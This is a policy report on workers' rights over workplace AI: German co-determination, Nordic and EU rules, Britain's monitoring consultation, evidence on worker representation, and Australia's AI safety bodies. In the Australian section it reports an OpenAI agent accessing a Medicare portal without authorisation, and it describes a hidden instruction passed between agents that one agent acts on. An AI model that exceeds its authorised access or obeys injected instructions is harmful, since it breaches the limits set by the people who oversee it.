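The council's strongest right is in section 87, which gives it co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court reads this much more broadly than the literal wording. In practice the right covers any system capable of monitoring staff, according to the CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for heads of personnel. A company therefore can't avoid the council by saying it bought the ranking software to plan shifts. Covington adds that the right extends to systems that were already running when the employees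 elected their first council.

Other rights depend on how the employer uses the software. Section 95 requires the council's approval for guidelines on whom to recruit, transfer or dismiss, even if the employer used AI to draft them. Section 91 lets the council demand relief from a special burden, which could include an exhausting pace of work, but only if the burden results from a change "in obvious contradiction" to established findings of ergonomics. That is hard to show before anybody has been hurt.

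If the talks over the ranking software fail, either side can take the matter to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter further and votes again, this time with the chair. The chair's vote in effect decides the matter, so the two sides may argue as hard over the choice of chair as over the software.

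The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. It might allow the employer to rank teams but not individuals, or forbid the use of rankings in dismissals. A side that thinks the committee has exceeded its powers has two weeks to go to court. The council cannot call a strike instead, because the act forbids industrial action between a works council and an employer.

Austrian law comes closer to a veto over the most intrusive systems. If a control system affects human dignity, the employer may not use it without a works agreement, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023).

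A German works agreement binds the employer directly, and an employee can't waive the rights it grants without the works council's consent. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on subjects the conciliation committee can decide, such as monitoring, the old terms remain in force until the two sides agree on new ones. An employer can drop a voluntary guide like Australia's at any time.

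The *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement written by the Bavarian employers' association vbw, shows some of what employers are willing to accept. Under it, the employer trains staff in good time on the specific AI system, only during normal working hours and at its own cost. The training must cover how to operate the system, how it works and which privacy settings it has. In Australia, the minister had to ask employers to give staff time for training, whereas vbw included it in its own draft, perhaps partly because it knew that a works council would ask for it anyway.

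### ChatGPT on private accounts

A Hamburg labour court case involving a global medical technology manufacturer shows a limit on co-determination. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the company published guidelines on its intranet and let employees voluntarily use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, through private accounts and at their own expense. The works council asked the court for a temporary injunction to ban the tools and remove the guidelines.

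The court refused on 16 January 2024. According to LexBlog, it held that the council had no right of co-determination under the parts of section 87 on employees' conduct, technical monitoring, and health and safety. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser.

The court's reasoning on monitoring is convincing. ChatGPT's developer may keep a record of what an employee asks, but the employee's manager can't read it. The court's point that the use was voluntary is weaker. If colleagues who use ChatGPT finish a report in half the time, the others may soon feel they have to use it too, even though nobody has ordered them to.

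An employer could use the ruling as a loophole, but its business information would end up in accounts it doesn't control, and it couldn't require anyone to use the tool. The ruling also applies only to employers that provide no AI infrastructure, according to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024). Once a company buys licences and runs the accounts itself, its administrators may be able to see who used the tool and when, which reopens the argument about monitoring.

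No higher German court has a documented ruling on generative AI at work, but two later decisions on older technology are still useful. In one, the Federal Labour Court treated headsets as subject to co-determination even though the employer could not assign them to individual employees, according to the personnel managers' association SHRM. Because the headset system concerned more than one workplace, the court held that the decision belonged to the central works council, which represents the whole company, and not to the local one. Companies often introduce AI tools at all their sites at once, so the people who know a particular workplace best may have no direct part in the negotiation.

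The other decision came from the Cologne appeal court in July 2025. An employer must give the council documents that don't exist yet if it can easily generate them from its files with software it already has, according to LAG Köln's *Newsletter Winter 2025* (2025). The case was not about AI, but if a ranking system stores its results only as data until somebody runs a report, an employer can now hardly refuse to give the council a report because none exists yet.

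The table applies these rules to four kinds of tool, but real cases depend on the details. For example, Covington notes that a drafting assistant would not normally need the council's approval under section 95. It may still fall under section 87 if it records what each person does.

| AI tool | Works council's strongest right | Can the employer go ahead without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that staff may use through private accounts | Information | Yes, under the Hamburg ruling |
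| Chatbot on company accounts that log each person's activity | Co-determination over monitoring | No; the conciliation committee settles a deadlock |
| Software that filters staff for redundancy | Approval of the selection guidelines | No; the conciliation committee settles a deadlock |
| Software that schedules machine repairs and records nothing about staff | Information and consultation | Yes, once it has consulted the council |

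### Duties that unions and employers write themselves

In the Nordic countries, much of the duty to consult comes from collective agreements. Denmark's main confederations of employers and unions, DA and LO, signed one on control measures in 2006. An employer who wanted to monitor staff needed a sound operational reason, could not use offensive methods, and had to keep the monitoring proportionate to its purpose. The employer also had to tell employees at least six weeks before the monitoring began, unless the warning would defeat the purpose or there was an urgent operational reason.

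The Danish agreement applies to monitoring whatever technology is used, so its terms fit ranking software well even though they were not written for AI. They give staff less power than German law does. The employer may go ahead after six weeks, and a union that thinks the monitoring is unjustified has to bring a case through the industrial dispute system.

Norway's confederations have had an agreement on computer systems since 1975. It lets employees elect a technology representative, to whom the employer must explain new systems in language that a non-specialist can follow. Sweden relies more on legislation. Its Co-determination Act of 1976 requires an employer to negotiate with the union before making an important change, but the employer makes the decision if the talks fail.

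The confederations can revise an agreement without waiting for parliament, and employers are more likely to respect rules that their own association negotiated. But the approach depends on strong unions and employers' associations. Roughly four in five Danish employees work under some collective agreement. A country with weak unions could put the six-week rule into law but would still lack strong unions to enforce it.

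### What EU law adds

Under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected employees before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and performance monitoring. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it until 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for high-risk systems in employment.

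This duty adds little for a German works council, except that an employer that stays silent could be fined. It will help more in workplaces without representatives, because the employer must tell employees directly. National authorities, not the AI Office, will enforce the duty. The act gives employees who learn about a ranking system this way no right to discuss it, and the employer can install it the next day.

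The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes much further, but only for people who work through digital platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. On a delivery app, only a human may decide to suspend a courier's account, and the courier can demand a written explanation and a review. The platform may not process data on the courier's emotional state. It must also consult workers' representatives about automated systems, and must pay for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

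Rather oddly, the directive entitles a courier to a human decision on a suspension but gives nothing to a warehouse employee managed with similar software by an ordinary employer. Lawmakers started with platform companies because those companies were early users of such software, but that does not justify limiting the protection to platform workers.

### Britain's consultation on monitoring

Employers in Britain have no general duty to consult staff about monitoring. They must consult on some health and safety matters, and 2% of a workforce can ask for a standing arrangement on information and consultation. Data protection law requires employers to assess the risks of intrusive monitoring. According to *Make Work Pay*, by the union federation TUC, the Labour Party promised before it took office that proposals for surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and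 negotiation, with a view to agreement.

The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) is much less definite. It was open for responses from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covers tools that collect or analyse information about workers, whether or not they use AI. In it, the government sets out three options, expresses no preference and says that doing nothing "remains a legitimate outcome". The British Retail Consortium (BRC) says in its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* that the government had at first intended to present a statutory code as its lead proposal.

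An employee could not bring a claim merely because an employer ignored the statutory code. But if she won a case for something else, such as unfair dismissal, the tribunal could raise her compensation by up to 25%, for example from £12,000 to £15,000. An employer that logged every keystroke would pay nothing under the code unless it lost such a case. The code would also do less for many gig workers, who can't claim unfair dismissal.

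The strongest option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with a union, or with elected representatives where there is no union. The two sides would have to try to agree, but the employer could go ahead without an agreement. Tribunals would enforce the procedure, perhaps by ordering employers to pay staff, but might not stop the software from being used. This option needs an act of parliament, so it would take the longest. The third option, guidance without legal force, would be quickest, but the government concedes it might have little effect on the employers least likely to follow good practice.

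Even the strongest option would give British workers much less than section 87 gives a German works council. But the paper also includes a question about what should happen if representatives object, and one possible answer is that the employer should not proceed without agreement "in specified high-risk cases". That would be close to co-determination for tools such as continuous or biometric monitoring.

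The government is also unsure how many employers monitor their staff. It cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations tracked employees' digital activity, compared with one in five in earlier research by the data protection regulator. But these are different surveys, and other estimates run from 20% to 85%. The TUC cites a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology, but that survey dates from 2020 and covered only union members.

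No government response is documented so far. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the government as considering the matter. DSIT, one of the two departments behind the paper, ceased to exist about two weeks after the consultation opened, which probably made a response harder. If ministers act, a duty limited to high-risk monitoring seems the best choice, because the code would mostly take effect after an employee had been harmed and gone to a tribunal.

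### Delay and cost

German employers want to weaken the kind of rights that British unions want. In September 2026 their confederation, the BDA, called for a reform of the Works Constitution Act, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. The BDA complained that co-determination dangerously slows the introduction of new equipment. It wants deadlines for negotiations and, in urgent cases, a right for employers to decide provisionally without the works council or the conciliation committee. Its president, Rainer Dulger, said lost orders and delayed digitalisation would eventually cost jobs.

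Some councils do abuse their position. The law firm Luther, which takes the employers' side, describes councils that obstruct software on principle and exercise the right only for its own sake. The broad reading of section 87 makes this easier, since a council can hold up almost any program that records a user's name. The union IG Metall replied that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should be stronger, as the Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reported. No one has documented how long negotiations over AI take on average, so neither side can show how common serious delays are.

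Giving employers a right to decide provisionally would suit an urgent security update but not ranking software, since an employer could collect months of data on individuals before anyone ruled on whether it should have that data. Much would depend on who decides what is urgent, because an employer that feels pressed by competitors will treat most decisions as urgent.

Employers can already save time without a change in the law. The act lets an employer and works council set up a standing conciliation committee, so they don't have to find a chair during a dispute. They can also sign one framework agreement on AI and add a short annex for each new system, as in the vbw model. These measures work only if the council cooperates, but they would deal with many routine cases.

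The costs fall almost entirely on the employer, which pays for the expert, the committee's chair and any outside members. Ignoring the council can be more expensive because, according to Covington, a court may suspend a system that is already running or find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. An expert's fee is small next to the price of the software for a company with thousands of staff, but it could be a good reason for a firm with 40 employees not to buy the software at all. The British government raises a similar worry about small businesses without a personnel department.

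Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting co-determination, and it expects employers and unions to develop the proposals. In December 2026 the two sides had a joint position on the opportunities of AI for the economy but could not agree on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). German unions already have in law what Australian unions are asking for, so they have little reason to give it up in a joint paper.

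### Workplaces with no council or union

The most serious objection is that most German employees don't have a works council. Only 7% of establishments have one, according to a study by the employer-friendly German Economic Institute cited in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. These are mainly large companies, so councils still represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. The law gave councils new rights over AI in 2021, but employees don't have to elect a council.

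Employees without a council keep some individual rights. Section 81 requires the employer to tell them how planned technology will affect their jobs, and to consult them on anything that might affect their health and safety. But nobody negotiates for them, and no committee can impose conditions on the software. They may get some protection if other parts of the company have councils, because on matters that concern the whole company, a central works council can also act for sites without a council.

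Public employees have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal law has no special rules on AI, which surprised some observers and led to calls for an amendment. The missing rules may matter less than they seem to, since much of a German works council's power over AI comes from the section on monitoring, which doesn't mention AI.

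The same gap exists across Europe. In June 2026 four EU agencies brought governments, employers and unions together in Brussels to discuss AI at work. One of the groups they set up is meant to reach small firms and the self-employed, where AI is spreading "with the least institutional support", according to the EU training agency Cedefop. In Britain, the government's strongest option would let staff without a union elect representatives. That would help in an office or a warehouse, but much less in platform work, where couriers may never meet.

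Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, argues that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI but that standards above company level will be indispensable (Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*). He clearly sympathises with the unions, but his point is practical. Hundreds of councils may be negotiating over the same software, each with its own expert, and none is important enough to the supplier to get the product changed. An industry-wide agreement could settle the common questions once, and would also cover firms without a council if they belong to the employers' association that signed it.

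## What is known about the effects of consulting workers

Economists have tested some of what German employers and unions claim about co-determination, mostly with data from before generative AI spread. Their main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Plants with a works council tend to be larger, more productive and better paying than those without one, so economists who simply compared the two groups would attribute to the council advantages that come from size.

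*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* found that employees of Norwegian firms with worker representatives on the board earned more and had steadier pay. But these firms were also larger and more often unionised. Among firms of similar size and unionisation, representation made little or no difference.

An experiment that assigned consultation to firms at random would avoid this. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), who studied Finland, note in *Voice at Work* that anonymous staff surveys raised job satisfaction and reduced resignations in field experiments in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing. They knew of no such experiment in a country more like Finland. The next best evidence comes from laws that cover some firms but not other, similar ones.

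### Seats on company boards

In 1994, Germany changed which stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Corporations founded before 10 August that year had to keep doing so, while those founded later had to only if they grew past 500 employees. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) describe how they and Jörg Heining compared the two groups using social security records. They used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, as a further check.

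In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, but let each firm and its staff negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council. If the two sides could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on a governing body of the firm's choice. This is much closer to consultation than to co-determination, because workers could voice their views but had very little power to decide. Harju and colleagues compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law.

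A 2015 law required private companies in France with at least 1,000 employees to put workers on their boards. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compares firms just above that size with firms just below it. An older rule on collective dismissals starts at the same threshold, so the paper subtracts the differences between the two groups that existed before 2015. This method works only if the older rule's effect stayed constant.

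| Reform | Effect of representation on pay | Effect on jobs | Effect on investment and productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994 | 1.0% higher, not statistically significant | None on staff turnover | Slightly more capital-intensive, if anything |
| Finland, 1991 | About 2% higher, marginally significant | Moves from a job into non-employment down by about 2 percentage points a year | Labour productivity up by about 7% |
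| France, 2015 | No clear effect | Share of fixed-term contracts down by 1 to 2 percentage points in most estimates | No sign of harm |

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) gives the German pay estimate a margin of error from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 3.9%. Even a 3.9% rise would be well below the 10% to 20% that American union members typically earn over other workers. German firms with worker directors invested no less than other firms, which weakens the case against co-determination. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that workers with a share of control would start "eating up" the firm, and that investors would stay away.

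The Finnish result is the best evidence that consulting workers raises productivity, but it is imprecise, with a margin of error running from under 1% to about 14%. Finland was also in a severe recession, when a manager who explains the accounts honestly may persuade staff to accept changes that save jobs. The same might not happen in a boom. In 2008 Finland extended a right to workplace representation to staff in firms with as few as 20 employees, and this had much less effect.

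Studies in Germany, Norway, Finland and France found no sign that firms try to stay just below the size at which worker representation becomes compulsory, as they would if it were very costly. But the reason Finnish workers most often gave for not using their right to representation was that their employer opposed it. Some employers evidently expect representation to be costly and find it cheaper to oppose it than to stay small.

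Jäger, Noy and Schoefer also examined ten reforms across Europe since the 1960s and compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no reform at the time. They found no significant effect on the growth of wages, productivity or GDP per head. This is weaker evidence, because many of the reforms came during crises and alongside other new laws.

The effects are probably small because the rights are weak. Worker directors are nearly always in the minority, and fewer than 5% of those in Finland thought they could affect strategy. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025) found in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* that employee directors in France have limited access to board committees. Many European managers also listen to staff without being legally required to, and industry-wide agreements already settle much of what workers would ask for. According to Isabelle Ferreras's website,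 the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, a French government advisory body, concluded in June 2026 that economic efficiency alone could not justify having more worker directors. This evidence supports that conclusion, but it also gives employers little reason to fear a law requiring more of them.

### Works councils when robots arrive

German works councils discuss matters that company boards rarely do, such as which software will rank warehouse staff. The closest evidence on councils and new technology comes from *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), a study of German plants that installed their first industrial robots between 2015 and 2018. The sample had 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, and about half of the workers were in plants that adopted robots.

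The economists matched each worker in a plant with new robots to a similar worker in a plant without any. The two workers had the same sex, broad occupation and industry, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. The economists measured how much robots changed a worker's chance of staying at the plant, separately for plants with and without a council. The difference between the two results is their estimate of how much a council changed the effect of robots.

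Workers with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer. That is a large effect, since only about 12% of workers had left after three years. Workers aged 55 and over gained most. They were 2 points more likely to have a job at all, whereas younger workers who left usually found another one. Councils also seem to have prevented pay cuts for older workers and those in routine manual jobs, keeping their wages about 3.5% higher.

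Training may explain part of this. The share of staff in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with a council, and the gap widened to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived. Plants with councils also bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity then grew faster. The councils did not hinder the adoption of robots, which counts against the German employers' complaint about delay. But the study did not measure how long the negotiations took, and a few months' delay matters less for a robot that will run for years than for software that will soon be out of date.

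Where replacements were hard to find, the council made little difference, because employers had their own reasons to keep people. This suggests that a council matters most when workers are easy to replace, which is how an employer that expects AI to do much of the work may see its staff.

The study's weakness is that nobody assigned councils to plants at random. Plants where employees organise an election may differ from others in ways the records do not capture, such as how much people trust management. *Separating introduction effects from selectivity effects* shows how misleading this can be. Firms that later had a works council were already growing faster than others, and their growth slowed after the council was introduced. They hired fewer people but dismissed no more than before.

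Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Representatives*, partly avoided this problem by using retirements, which can open a council seat for reasons unrelated to the state of the firm. They found that electing blue-collar representatives reduced involuntary job losses and had no effect on wages. This makes the robot study's result on job security more credible. The productivity gains are less certain. According to IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?*, the average benefit has shrunk over 20 years.

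### What workers say about AI

The main evidence on consultation about AI comes from surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD reports that in early 2022 it surveyed over 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the answers concern older kinds of AI.

Most workers surveyed were positive about AI. According to Pearson (2025), a deputy director at the OECD, 79% said AI had improved their performance and 63% said it had improved their enjoyment of work. Workers also worried about more intense work and the collection of their data, according to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the main report on the surveys, found that many workers trusted their employers to introduce AI well, but that trust could be higher. Outcomes were better for workers whose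 employers trained or consulted them.

This does not prove that consultation caused the better outcomes. A considerate manager may both consult staff and choose better tools. An employer may ask for opinions about a translation program that everybody wants, but install tracking software without asking. People who like their jobs may also remember a short briefing as a consultation. A survey of current workers will miss those who lost their jobs when the software arrived, whether or not they were consulted. In the Norwegian study, an apparent benefit of representation nearly disappeared after two adjustments, and the same could happen here.

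The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers, and added more industries. Two of the original seven countries, Canada and France, dropped out, which will make it harder to measure change since 2022.

The first brief, OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, came out on 1 December and covers hiring and job security. No figures from the new survey on consulted workers have been documented so far. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that 39% of employers that use AI had added staff over the year and 11% had cut them. The OECD concluded that AI was not yet displacing workers on a large scale, but posed a greater risk to people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and employees of large companies.

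Danish payroll data are less encouraging. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) tracks firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment in firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Both findings can be true, since a company may add staff and still add fewer than it would have without AI.

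The Danish firms shrank by hiring less, not by dismissing people. This matters for consultation because the clearest benefit of works councils is that they protect people who already have jobs. A council can object to a dismissal much more easily than to a decision not to advertise a job. Research on whether councils themselves reduce hiring is mixed. If they do, young applicants could face fewer openings both because of the software and because the council protects existing employees.

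### From tripartite advice to law

Finland is also a rare case where a tripartite committee's advice can be traced through to a law and its results. Before the 1991 reform, the government appointed a committee of officials, unions and employers' associations. In 1987 the committee unanimously recommended that workers should have a voice in running their firms, but its members disagreed sharply about what form this should take. Employers wanted each firm to choose, while the government and unions wanted the law to prescribe one form.

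They compromised by letting firms negotiate, with a fixed rule for those that could not agree. The government's bill followed this compromise closely. Parliament passed it in 1990 after a further dispute about the threshold, which the Social Democrats wanted to set at 30 employees instead of 150. By spring 1992, about 81% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had introduced representation or planned to.

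This committee had one question to answer and a government willing to legislate, and some national forums lack one or both. The committee also may not have caused the law, since a coalition that included the Social Democrats might have passed something similar anyway. For AI, Australia's forum and Singapore's council are too new to judge, and neither has documented effects on workplaces. Case studies, such as those that Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) collected for the ILO in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, can help explain how an agreement came about but cannot establish what would have happened without one.

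On 17 April 2026, governments, employers and unions agreed on the first tripartite conclusions about AI in manufacturing, a sector with almost 500 million workers. Experts from 54 countries had negotiated for five days, according to the ILO. They recommended better training, safe working conditions, attention to regulation and stronger social dialogue. The global union federation IndustriALL stressed that the text also covers work intensity, wages and privacy. The ILO's Governing Body was to decide in November whether to approve the conclusions for dissemination. That decision is undocumented, and approval would only allow the ILO to circulate the text, which would not bind factory owners.

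Frank Hagemann, an ILO director, said productivity and workers' rights were "not trade-offs but shared goals". The Finnish and German studies partly support him, since job security and productivity rose together. But neither study covered software that makes people work faster, which may well benefit employers while harming staff.

A review of 245 AI ethics guidelines found that more than 60% discussed work but fewer than 20% mentioned the ILO or its standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, who cite the review in an ILO working paper, both work for the ILO and so have an interest in its being cited. A company could also consult its staff properly without knowing about the ILO. Their more important point is that common AI ethics principles have no clear equivalent of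 the right to collective bargaining, so an employer could follow them and treat each worker fairly without ever negotiating with a union.

### What a convincing study would need

A government could learn much more by introducing a duty to consult in stages. Britain could, for example, require consultation on monitoring software in firms with at least 250 employees in the first year, 100 in the second and 50 in the third. Researchers could then compare firms that had just come under the duty with slightly smaller ones not yet covered. Choosing at random which regions or industries went first would be even better, because large and small firms differ in many ways.

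The thresholds should not coincide with those of another employment law, or researchers would face the same problem as in France. Employers might rush to install software before their turn came, so researchers would have to start measuring well before anyone knew the dates. Monthly payroll records like Denmark's would capture hiring as well as dismissals. Researchers would also need injury and sickness records, and would need to question people who had left as well as those who stayed.

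Researchers would also have to check whether firms really consulted anyone. In Finland, the law changed practice in only about half of the firms it only just covered. If consultation reduced yearly injuries from 10 to 8 per 100 workers, but only half the firms did anything new, the average would fall only to 9. Researchers running a small study could easily miss that drop and conclude that consultation was useless.

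The AI Act's duty to inform workers will produce less evidence than it could, because it starts on the same day in every member state and leaves no EU country for comparison. The Platform Work Directive may produce more, because any country that missed the December deadline can be compared with those that met it. But governments that are late may also be less interested in enforcing the rules, so a difference between countries would be hard to interpret.

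Testing information, consultation and co-determination separately would be most useful, because legislators have to choose between them. German works councils have all three rights, so studies of them cannot separate the effects of each. A government could give some firms only a duty to inform and others a duty to consult. It would have to start collecting data before either duty began, because it could not measure later how workers felt before the software arrived.

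## Dividing the tasks: Australia's institute, forum and planned regulator

Legislators also have to decide which public body does which job. Australia is a useful case because within a year its government announced a safety institute, set up the tripartite forum, opened an Office of AI and promised a regulator for frontier developers. Each was a response to a different pressure, and there is no documented plan for how the bodies should work together.

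### From guardrails to a regulator

In 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, was promoting ten mandatory guardrails for AI. Under a new AI Act, the guardrails would have required developers to write risk-management plans, test their systems, handle complaints and accept outside assessment, according to Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Businesses objected, especially large technology companies, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a pause. On 2 December 2025, when Husic was no longer a minister, the government published its National AI Plan, which put the guardrails on hold and relied on existing laws for the time being.

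The plan did include A$29.9 million for a safety institute. Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, and the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, had announced the institute the month before in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The Greens senator David Shoebridge called the plan a "toothless tiger". The conservative opposition said it was "written by unions, for unions", but was pleased there would be no AI Act.

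The government changed course seven months later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's press release *AI in Australia's interests* (15 July 2026) announced Australian standards for AI, which he expected to put into law in early 2027. An Office of AI opened in his department the same day to coordinate the standards. The law firm Baker McKenzie described this as a shift from voluntary guidance to a single national framework. But most of the detail concerned large data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply, use less power when the grid was under strain and save water.

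Five days later, ministers listed five priorities for AI safety. The communications minister was to lead on a law giving AI companies a duty of care, and the attorney-general on privacy reform. Safety at work went to the tripartite forum, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, without authorisation. The breach would lead to the extension of Albanese's standards to frontier models, but his government apparently did not know about it when he announced the standards nearly four weeks later, in July. OpenAI told the government in September, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

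The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), one was to consider making companies report such incidents, and another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. On 10 November, Albanese announced the regulator. Every frontier company operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, allow independent evaluation of its models, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The government has not yet set the penalties.

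Husic's list included risk management and outside assessment, so the government has revived much of what it shelved, but only for frontier companies.

A parliamentary committee on AI, appointed in August, was due to report on 30 November. It had delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee endorsed a safety regulator and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. None of its recommendations is law yet.

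### The institute's first months

The AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and one of the department's policy divisions was responsible for setting it up. It has no documented statute of its own. Kate Conroy leads it, a position ranked as general manager (Fraser, 2026). Paul Salmon, an expert in safety science, leads its research in that field, and other staff have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind. The institute's headcount is undocumented.

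In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in mid-2026, Charlton set out three goals for the institute: to test new models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks, and to represent Australia's interests in international work on AI. He said the institute "works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself". In May, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks.

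One of the institute's two main projects, with the Gradient Institute, a research body, will produce a framework for analysing risks from groups of AI agents. For example, a supplier's agent might read a message with a hidden malicious instruction and pass it to a customer's agent, which acts on it. Each company may have tested its own agent properly, but neither can see the whole chain. In the other project, the national science agency CSIRO leads research on how people can oversee and verify very capable systems, with support from the institute and British partners. Charlton expected results later in 2026, but none are documented so far.

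Charlton also said the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners within its first month, but he did not name any models or developers. The institute has no documented access agreement with any developer and has published no test results, so outsiders can't yet judge its testing.

The institute's connection with workplace law is even weaker. In February the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations planned to use information from the institute in its analysis of gaps in workplace law. But it did not list the institute among the agencies that would comment on the draft, and there is no evidence that the institute has supplied any information. This is consistent with Charlton's speech, which left everyday problems, including harmful surveillance of workers, to existing regulators and was otherwise devoted to the institute's work on frontier risks.

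### What A$29.9 million pays for

The institute's money covers four financial years, from July 2025 to June 2029. Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a list of budget measures for a senator, gives the total as A$29.8 million, with A$7.9 million a year after that. The difference of A$0.1 million doesn't affect the calculation. No split by year is documented, so an even spread is the simplest assumption:

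A$29.9 million ÷ 4 = about A$7.5 million a year.

If a third of this goes on computing, contractors, travel and secure rooms, about A$5 million is left for staff. If a specialist costs A$300,000 a year, including pension contributions and office costs, the institute could employ 16 people. It could employ 12 at A$400,000 each, which may be closer to what it takes to hire someone from an AI company, or 19 at A$250,000.

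Sixteen people have to cover all three goals. If six manage the institute, advise regulators and attend international meetings, the other ten could form two testing teams of five. One team might test models' hacking abilities and the other their behaviour as agents, which would leave nobody to test for biological risks. If each test took a team six weeks, and the team worked 48 weeks a year, the institute could test eight models a year in those two areas. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in September 2026 alone, so the institute would have to choose carefully which models to test.

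Running existing tests would be cheap. Each attempt at UK AISI's simulated company network cost about US$85 with Claude Opus, so ten attempts with each of eight models would cost about US$6,800 at that price. Designing and building such a network, however, takes specialists' time. The agreement to share British methods may therefore be worth more to Australia than another million dollars for computing.

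The funding after 2029 is an advantage because it lets the institute offer long-term jobs. But A$7.9 million a year is only about 6% more than the annual average for the first four years. If pay rises by 3% a year, it will pay for slightly fewer staff than before.

In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the member of parliament Kate Chaney argues for spending up to A$100 million a year on the institute, much more than it gets now. She compares this with a federal budget of A$735 billion. On the same assumptions, A$100 million would pay for about 220 people. Australia would probably struggle to find that many good people quickly, given that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. Yet the current funding looks too small if the institute must also evaluate models for the new regulator, whose own budget is undocumented.

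### Eight tasks, four questions

Besides money, a body needs the legal power a task requires, access to the relevant information, staff with the right expertise, and enough independence that the losing side will accept the result. A body that lacks expertise can borrow a specialist from another agency. A lack of legal power is harder to fix, because usually only parliament can grant it.

The table applies these questions to eight tasks as Australia's bodies stand in December 2026.

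| Task | Legal power | Information | Expertise | Independence from | Who has what it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early testing of frontier models | Right of access, or the developer's consent | The unreleased model | Model testing and security | Developers | The institute has expertise but no right of access |
| Incident tracking | Duty on developers to report | Developers' logs | Cybersecurity and model behaviour | Developers and the agencies affected | Nobody yet; the planned regulator would receive reports |
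| Technical standards | None to write them; a law to make them binding | Test results and industry practice | Measurement | Developers | The institute can help write them; the Office of AI coordinates the law |
| Checking hiring and rostering tools | Right to employers' records and suppliers' software | Applications, rosters and settings | Statistics, software and employment law | Employers and unions | Split between the Fair Work Ombudsman and the institute |
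| Labour-market monitoring | Access to official records | Pay, vacancies and job losses | Economics | Ministers and both sides of industry | The labour department and Jobs and Skills Australia, though the department also advises the minister |
| Workplace guidance | None | Experience from workplaces | Knowledge of the jobs | Either side alone | The forum |
| Settling disputes | Power to make binding decisions | Evidence from both sides | Employment law, with technical advice | Both sides | The Fair Work Commission, but it may need technical help |
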